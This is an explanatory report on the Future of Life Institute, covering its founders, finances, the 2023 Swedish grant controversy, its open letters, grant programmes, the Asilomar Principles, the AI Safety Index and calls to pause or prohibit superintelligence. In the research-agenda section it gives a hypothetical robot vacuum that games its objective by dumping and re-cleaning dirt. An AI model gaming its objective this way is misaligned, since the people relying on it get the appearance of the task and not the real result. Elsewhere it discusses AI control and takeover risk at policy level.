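# The Future of Life Institute's Blog and News Pages

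## What the site publishes, who writes it and who pays

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to FLI's *Our history*, it held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that May. FLI's *About us* says that volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the organisation at first. It still puts the staff at "20+", but *Our people* names 38, of whom 20 work on policy. Staff work from offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, and remotely elsewhere. All five founders sit on the board. Tegmark, president for most of FLI's history, is now its chair, and Aguirre is president and chief executive.

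FLI first presented itself as a supporter of research. *Future of Life Institute*, its entry on the member list of the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and nonprofits, gives its mission as supporting research that safeguards life and developing "optimistic visions of the future". That mission statement opens with the verb "catalyze", as does the one in FLI's 2021 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces. By January 2023 FLI instead described its mission as steering transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. Its homepage in early 2025 kept that wording and listed the risks as AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

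FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* now says that FLI exists to "advocate for a human future" and to steer technology towards "pro-human outcomes". Since 2026, FLI has used "pro-human" to describe its coalition and AI that serves people and does not replace them. Advanced AI is now the only technology that the mission names. FLI's campaign page, *Protect what's human*, invites visitors to "join the fight". FLI has also begun to make larger claims for itself. A joint press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls FLI "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". Whether it is the oldest depends heavily on what counts as a think tank, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that works on the same risk, dates from 2000.

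FLI has not removed older material from its site. Its staff page still includes the statement that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology", but since 2025 FLI has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A sentence from the site is therefore weak evidence of FLI's current views unless the reader knows its date and the kind of page it appears on.

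### Kinds of page

Staff and guests write the articles, which FLI calls posts. Guests have included Eric Gastfriend, who wrote in 2015 about the share of all scientists in history who are alive today, and an evangelical thinker who wrote in 2026 about Protestant views of work and technology. A guest article is good evidence of its author's opinion and of FLI's willingness to publish it, but of little else. An article's age also matters. FLI's *Our content* recommends three introductions to everyone, on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and these are dated 2015 and 2018.

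The site's statements are brief reactions to news events in the name of FLI or one of its staff. Recent ones appear in FLI's *Media room*. In September 2026 Mark Brakel, the director of policy, responded to a joint text by heads of state with a call to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human direction. In November Michael Kleinman, the head of US policy, responded to the Senate election results under the headline "The pro-human movement is winning". Such statements are good evidence of FLI's position on a given day but poor evidence about the event itself. Kleinman, for example, was a campaigner describing his own campaign's success.

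FLI issues press releases in its own name, usually about something it has organised. In March 2026, for example, it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. Such a release is a reliable source for what FLI announced, but the state's own documents are a better source for what Florida committed to doing.

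The policy papers are the best guide to what FLI would put into law. In recent ones, FLI argues against legal personhood for AI, sets out liability for catastrophic harm, and comments on draft EU rules for evaluating models and enforcing the AI Act. FLI says its policy team and board decide these positions, so the papers, unlike guest articles, represent the organisation's position.

An open letter is a short public text that FLI hosts or organises and that people sign by name. It states the signatories' views, and a partner sometimes helps draft it, as the youth network Encode Justice did in 2023. FLI lists 11,251 signatures for the 2015 letter on research priorities, 31,810 for the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, and 134,015 for the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. FLI titled the 2025 text *Statement on Superintelligence*, but it has the form of an open letter. A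 signature is evidence that someone agrees with the text, but not that they agree with FLI's wider programme.

The monthly newsletter combines updates on FLI's work with policy news, research and reading tips. Staff also write specialist newsletters under their own names. Risto Uuk covers the EU AI Act, and Brakel writes a monthly column on AI policy. Gus Docker now hosts the podcast, which has run since 2015. Guests express their own views. They have included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose money FLI refuses.

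### Dates and counts

The dates on the site need checking against other sources. *FLI Open Letters* dates the research letter 28 October 2015, but the same list includes an economists' letter, dated 19 June 2015, that describes itself as inspired by the research letter. FLI's own history ties the research letter to a conference in Puerto Rico on 2 to 5 January. The references in iiab.live's *Future of Life Institute*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, include a report by Michael del Castillo in the Upstart Business Journal, published on 15 January 2015, about a letter that Elon Musk had signed. The research letter was therefore public by mid-January, about nine months before the date on the list.

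The date on the superintelligence letter is wrong in the opposite direction. FLI lists it under 22 September 2025, but Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, covered it for Fortune as a new letter on the morning of 22 October. FLI's press release for the same launch is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after the launch. A typing error could explain the first date, and a later edit or re-upload could explain the second, but FLI explains neither. Other entries have similar date problems. For example, FLI lists its letter in support of a UN ban on nuclear weapons under June 2018, although states adopted the treaty in July 2017.

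Readers can't determine the earliest or latest possible date of a text from the page alone. The surest check is a news report from the week of publication. The newsletter also helps, because each edition covers the events of the preceding weeks.

Audience figures are similarly loose. One page lists "41,000+" newsletter subscribers in the body text and "70,000+" in the footer. The homepage footer gave 40,000 in early 2025, so FLI has probably updated the footer but not the body text, which would make the higher number the current one. FLI claims over 100 million views for the first of its short films about autonomous weapons on its history page, but 75 million or more for two films together in *Communications*.

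### Money

Elon Musk was FLI's first large donor. VICE World News puts his gifts at $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021, and FLI's *Finances* credits him with the seed money for its first grant programme in AI safety. The $10 million came in instalments. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a digest of the organisation's US tax returns, shows $2.1 million in contributions from all donors for 2015 and a total of about $10.4 million for 2015 to 2018. FLI reported no salaries before 2021.

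In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI crypto tokens that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million, which agrees well with FLI's tax return for that year. VICE World News gives $25 million, the size of the grant programme FLI launched in 2021. The tokens had lost value by the time FLI sold them, and it recorded losses on asset sales of $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, together nearly a third of the original value.

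| Year | Contributions ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year's end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

In the FAQ, FLI says that Buterin's donation created "our endowment" and guarantees its independence. FLI's tax returns only partly support the first claim. Its $5.1 million in net assets could not have covered most of the $46.2 million it reports spending in 2025, so most of the endowment must be held by another organisation. For 2024, an earlier version of FLI's *Finances* reports $85,000 from individual and new donors and says the endowment covered the rest, while the tax return for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions. The endowment money therefore apparently reaches FLI as an outside contribution. Tegmark's pay in 2023 and 2024 came from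 a related organisation, which also fits this explanation. ProPublica's digest gives only totals, so it does not show where the $379 million of 2022 went.

FLI also says that donors have no part in its decisions, except for Tallinn, who has given money and has sat on the board since the founding. Tax returns can't prove this, and the best outside evidence is a complaint by Buterin, the largest donor. CoinDesk (2026) reported that Buterin thinks FLI has moved away from the approach Buterin believed in, and raised this with FLI on "several occasions" before going public. FLI did not change course, which would be unlikely if Buterin controlled its decisions. Tallinn does have a say as a director, though FLI says that Tallinn has one vote of five and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

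The third claim is that FLI refuses money from AI companies. Its finance page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among them, and also rules out government money. ProPublica's figures don't include donors' names, so they can't be used to check this. FLI's stated rule covers companies but doesn't mention gifts from their owners, such as Musk's own donations. FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and time. But it has taken grants from Founders Pledge, which InfluenceWatch describes as an effective altruist group, and $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

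FLI's spending has changed along with its mission. In 2025 it spent $26.7 million on grants to other organisations, more than half of its total spending. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about three times as much as in 2024 and more than it spent on its own staff.

### The Swedish grant

FLI had to write about itself in January 2023, after a report by Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine and foundation. Expo reported on the 13th that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation set up by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, an online outlet that Expo called pro-Nazi. The outlet had published Holocaust revisionism, and one of its editors had urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. Expo's evidence was a letter of intent with Tegmark's signature, which Nya Dagbladet had filed with a Swedish county authority to show that its foundation would have funds. Expo also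 noted that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote for the outlet.

FLI's account shifted over five weeks. When Expo first asked, in mid-December, Tegmark replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo then produced the letter of intent, and Tegmark stopped answering. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to, and a law firm repeated this just before Christmas. After the article appeared, Tegmark posted a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In it he criticized Expo's headline as clickbait, noted that the Swedish state had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000, and said that FLI "makes no apologies for engaging with many people" across the political spectrum. He did not mention the letter. On 16 January he added a paragraph expressing regret.

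Two days later, FLI published its own account on its site, *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), in which it acknowledged the letter and described its seven-step grant process. The proposal had passed the fourth step, a notice of intent, in August 2022. It failed the fifth, a further check on the recipient, in November, when staff found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI denied nepotism, saying that the outlet had never paid Shapiro and that the proposal contained no money for him. It conceded that "our vetting was insufficient" and promised to ask for more information about organisations it did not already know.

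The letter of intent is public, and nobody has shown that any money was paid. The November rejection matters most to FLI's defence because it came before the press inquiry, but the only evidence for it is the word of FLI and its lawyers. Neither Expo nor VICE World News reported a document that proves it. Opinion still softened under FLI's forum post of the same FAQ. One commenter wrote that some forum members owed FLI an apology for assuming the worst, and the head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism apologised for calling too hastily for a response. Another critic maintained that the first statement had been "incredibly bad" and that pressure had produced the better one. The page on FLI's site gives no indication that there was an earlier statement.

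## The 2015 research letter, the grants and the 2017 Asilomar Principles

FLI's first grants came seven years before the Swedish case and grew out of the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paid for the conference. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Participants discussed law, economics, how and when people might build human-level AI, and whether an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was science or fiction. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

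FLI's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared within a week. In four paragraphs, it argues that AI had begun to work well enough to make money, so even small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more investment. AI's effect on society would therefore grow, and researchers should study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," the signatories wrote. They asked for research but not for a halt or a law. They did not mention extinction, and their only word for what might go wrong was "pitfalls".

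The letter was mild enough for people who agreed on little else to sign it. Its signatories include Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories on 11 January. FLI's page now gives "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on the counter.

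### The research agenda

The signatories attached a longer document to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which AI Magazine later published. It divides the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it once it is running.

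The difference between verification and validity matters most. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

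The agenda's discussion of law and economics consists mostly of questions. Who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, even if such cars halve the number of deaths? Which jobs will machines take first, and what policies would help?

Russell and colleagues compare safety research on AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks to home insurance. People insure a house without thinking that it will probably burn down, and they argue that a modest investment in safety research likewise requires only that the probability of such AI not be negligible. They add that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. This is a good argument for modest precautions, but the case for drastic ones, such as stopping AI development, depends on how large the risk is.

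### Musk's money and the 37 projects

Musk pledged $10 million within days of the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted in Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). FLI then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. According to FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a centre for AI policy could get up to $1.5 million. FLI excluded projects that would only make AI more capable. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

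Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, bringing the total FLI announced on 1 July 2015 to about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists the total as $6.5 million, and FLI does not explain the difference. FLI reserved the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas looked most promising.

Open Philanthropy's published account of its decision to contribute is the best evidence on how well the programme worked. Open Philanthropy praised the applicants and the review panel, but said FLI's summary of the first round had implied more very strong proposals than there were. Some good applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected long forms and small budgets had put them off, and that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots.

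A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, using FLI's figures. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, thought that four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow and that nine more were promising. The foundation had also become more worried that some researchers describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. Dewey had co-written the research agenda and helped to run the competition, and FLI staff read Open Philanthropy's review before publication, so its reservations are more credible than its praise.

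The review panel included Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and four of them eventually won grants. FLI now grades his company, Anthropic.

### Explaining the research

FLI required every finalist to summarise the project for laypeople in no more than 200 words, and writers for the site later turned some of the projects into articles. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to work on robots that explain themselves. The aim, according to FLI's grant page, *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, is for systems to "provide transparency on their representations, interpretations, choices, and decisions". Marquart (2016), in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, begins instead with robots that help travellers through a crowded airport, serve meals and schedule meetings. Marquart writes that people will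 want to talk to such machines in ordinary language and will expect answers as well as obedience. The article then introduces Veloso's CoBots, which carry items and act as guides indoors.

Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, uses the board game Go to introduce the work of Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. A human student of Go can explain a move to a teacher, who can then see what the student has misunderstood. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's champions, could not explain its moves. A doctor who uses AI to detect disease has the same problem, with more at stake. In the article, which also appears in FLI's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, Davey also discusses when a machine should check with a person before it acts. Weld's rule of thumb is that a system can go ahead with a plan if it has seen people take every step in it, but a person should first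 approve any plan that depends on a clever use of a rarely used step.

Both articles explain clearly to a newcomer why the problem matters. They are weaker evidence of whether the research succeeded, because FLI was writing about work it had funded.

Later rounds were narrower. In 2018 FLI spent more of Musk's money on the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In 2021, the year of Buterin's donation, it launched a $25 million programme on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It also funds doctoral students through the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. A call reproduced by the funding directory Granted AI, with a deadline of 21 November 2025, offers tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year for living costs at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000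 for research expenses. Fellows must work on AI existential safety, so an economist studying wages, who could have applied in 2015, would probably not qualify.

### The Asilomar Principles

FLI held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California, to find out whether AI researchers agreed on how to develop the technology. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how staff collected opinions from published reports, reduced them to a list of principles, and revised the list after surveying the invitees. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support. According to Gizmodo, the discussions were often contentious, but 23 principles passed.

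FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups: five on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". FLI now counts 5,720 signatures.

The fifth principle, Race Avoidance, is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. A company that spends six months on testing may lose its lead to one that does not, so each has a reason to test less than it would like. All of them would be better off with a common standard, but the principle does not specify one or who should set it. It also allows companies to race if they do not cut corners on safety.

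The nineteenth principle, Capability Caution, is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts do not agree on them. Weld accepted the wording but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which would distract people from unemployment and from terrorists with AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that if AI turns out weaker than expected, the preparations will have done no harm. That does not answer Weld's complaint that preparing takes attention away from other problems. Their exchange also shows a weakness of the 90% rule, since people can vote for the same sentence while disagreeing about what should follow from it.

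The last principle, Common Good, is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not a single state or organisation. This condition concerns the developers' purpose and does not require them to show first that they can control what they build. Under the principle before it, AI that improves itself recursively must be subject to "strict safety and control measures" but is not prohibited. In 2017, then, FLI treated building superintelligence as acceptable and was asking how people should do it.

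Some sympathetic researchers also objected. Bill Hibbard, who had signed the 2015 letter, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the two principles on transparency were "much too narrow". Those principles cover only why an AI system caused harm and the use of AI in court decisions. Hibbard wanted the public to know what advanced systems are for and how they work.

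A more basic objection is that the principles are not binding. They contain no penalties, deadlines or procedure for checking whether a signatory complies. FLI says that on 30 August 2018 California "unanimously adopts legislation in support" of the principles, but the measure was a concurrent resolution, which expresses legislators' views but creates no legal duties. FLI answers that the principles have been influential and guide its own work. That is a reasonable defence of a statement of values, though influence is hard to measure and the critics want compliance. By February 2026 Tegmark was making much the same complaint about the companies. In a statement about a dispute with the US Department of War, he said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to act.

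### Autonomous weapons

FLI first demanded a ban on weapons only months after the research letter. In the January 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues had merely asked whether anyone could define and enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. By August, according to FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), it had published an open letter calling for a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons. FLI's *Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for that letter, about three times as many as for the research letter. The 5,218 signatories of the 2018 pledge agreed that people should never leave the decision to kill to a machine. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged governments to start negotiating a legally binding treaty that November, at a review conference of the UN convention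 on certain conventional weapons.

### The AI Safety Index

In 2016 and 2017, FLI's writers explained what scientists were trying to do. Since December 2024, FLI's best-known research product has been the AI Safety Index, a report card on companies. For the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a panel graded six companies, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C.

FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged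 the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
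| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near dangerous thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Race Avoidance principle was meant to solve this problem.

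Small differences in grade mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Margins that small could come from one reviewer's choice of weights, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way. FLI also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

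The main criticism concerns who does the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. On FLI's page for the Index, one of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That may be true of their relations with the companies, but some have worked with FLI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2015 agenda and led one of the projects in the first grant round, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, FLI's partner on an open letter in 2023. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with FLI, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing the superintelligence statement it hosts. A panel this worried may well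 grade every company harshly, so the companies' ranking is more reliable than their letter grades.

Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. This is a fair point on some indicators, such as the one measuring whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also failed on governance and safety frameworks, and a company can publish a safety plan and a whistleblowing policy however it releases its models.

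## Calls to stop: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Asilomar Principles of 2017 left companies free to build superintelligence under strict controls. FLI's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

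The signatories argue that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks while companies raced to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They ask whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace them. They hold that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and that companies should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had recently written that developers might need independent review "at some point" before training new systems, and the signatories argue that this point has come.

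During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's supporting note does not justify this very high standard. It cites an OECD principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which allows reasonable risks. The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that products already on the market could stay there.

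Three weeks later FLI published a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists its seven recommendations:

- mandatory outside audits and certification
- regulation of access to computing power
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm caused by AI
- measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models
- more money for technical safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

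The seven measures do not include the pause itself, so governments could adopt all of them while the companies kept training. Most of FLI's later work on legislation has followed this list more closely than the letter's call for a pause.

### Who signed, and who did not

FLI's staff wrote the 2023 pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By the end of March, FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

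Some early signatures on the letter were false. FLI says someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and people then added others to the list "incorrectly and maliciously". The Guardian reported that the false signatories included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's Yann LeCun, who said publicly that he did not support the letter. FLI tightened its checks and now says that everyone "on top of the list" is genuine, which covers the famous names but not the tens of thousands below them.

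FLI now counts 31,810 signatories. The Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys attitudes to AI, once reported over 33,700 and described all of them as experts. FLI does not explain why its number is lower. The description is wrong because members of the public could sign through a form on the website.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed some of the earliest signatories in 2023 about their motives. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival, and many did not expect a six-month pause to happen. They signed mainly to warn about the speed of AI development. The signatures are therefore better evidence of widely shared unease than of support for a six-month pause.

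### Objections to the pause

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, rejected the letter within days. They argued that talk of powerful "digital minds" fed the hype that AI companies profit from and distracted from what those companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

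FLI replied in its FAQ that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also said it cared about present harms, and named discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. The critics had a point about present harms. The letter covers propaganda and lost jobs, but discrimination appears only in the FAQ, which came after the criticism. The charge of hype has since become much weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software.

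The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, makes almost the opposite complaint, pointing out that three years after the letter, people are still here and US unemployment is only 4.3%. This does not refute the signatories' warning about future systems, because they gave no date for any catastrophe. But it counts against their urgency, because companies have trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without the loss of control they feared.

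Other critics thought a pause could not work. Bill Gates told Reuters that it was unclear to him who would stop and whether every country would agree to. FLI answered that only a handful of companies could train such models and that regulators could define "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in training. It cited the biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules at a conference, also at Asilomar. But AI companies compete for customers and investors, while those biologists depended largely on public grants, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules.

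FLI also argued that six months was too short for rivals in other countries to catch up. But it concedes in its FAQ that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a six-month pause would end before regulators were ready. A pause long enough for them to prepare could let rivals catch up, so it would need the international agreement that Gates doubted.

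Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the mild research letter of 2015, refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. He argued in an essay for Time that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the halt by military means if necessary. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a six-month pause is inadequate. But FLI could answer that a modest request wins more signatures, and that a first pause would show that stopping is possible.

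### What the letter achieved

No laboratory paused, and on 30 May 2023 FLI complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), FLI wrote that its 2023 request "was not heeded".

The public was more receptive than the companies. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed one. YouGov polls found 58% to 61% support, and Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure partly to its own more neutral wording.

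FLI's claims about the letter's political influence grew over time. In the FAQ of March 2023, FLI said the letter had "added to momentum" that went far beyond FLI's own efforts. That September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. *Our Position on AI* (2024) likewise says the letter "kick-started regulatory conversations around the world".

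The 2023 pause letter got lawmakers' attention, but nobody can separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, released four months earlier, and GPT-4, released the same month. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited the letter when they called for a world summit on powerful AI, although they found parts of it alarmist. The European Commission had already proposed the Act in April 2021, and the FAQ mentions FLI's earlier support for it and for the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, was unimpressed by the first six months, saying in FLI's anniversary article that "no new laws have passed."

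### From a pause to a prohibition

In its May 2024 position, FLI still called for a pause in training the most advanced models and also called for a moratorium on superintelligence. The moratorium would last at least 15 years, and longer if developers could not yet offer "provable safety guarantees" or the world had not consented through some global deliberation process. FLI did not explain why it chose 15 years. It dismissed AI companies' own safety policies as a promise to pause voluntarily, under competitive pressure, once the danger was already obvious.

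*Statement on Superintelligence*, which FLI launched in October 2025, calls in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 letter, it sets no duration and does not ask for a pause in training, so companies could keep improving their models up to some point short of superintelligence. Both conditions are necessary for lifting the prohibition, but the statement does not commit signatories to lifting it once they are met.

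The statement was short enough to attract people who would probably not have agreed on a policy programme. FLI's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, as did five Nobel laureates, an adviser to the Pope on AI and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said in a newsletter that the signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

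The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. The letter's site later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI now lists 134,015.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the text was too vague to turn into policy. It names no body to judge whether scientists agree and sets no required level of public support. The letter's site describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a threshold that AI would reach sooner.

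The condition of scientific consensus would also require researchers to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone had built one to test. They could rely on mathematical proofs and on experiments with weaker systems, but if neither convinced them, the prohibition would become permanent. Russell, who signed the statement, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Regulators do require makers of aircraft and medicines to show that a product is safe before they sell it, but those makers can build and test prototypes first. The signatories fear that even a prototype of superintelligence would be dangerous.

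### The poll

FLI released a poll alongside the letter to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

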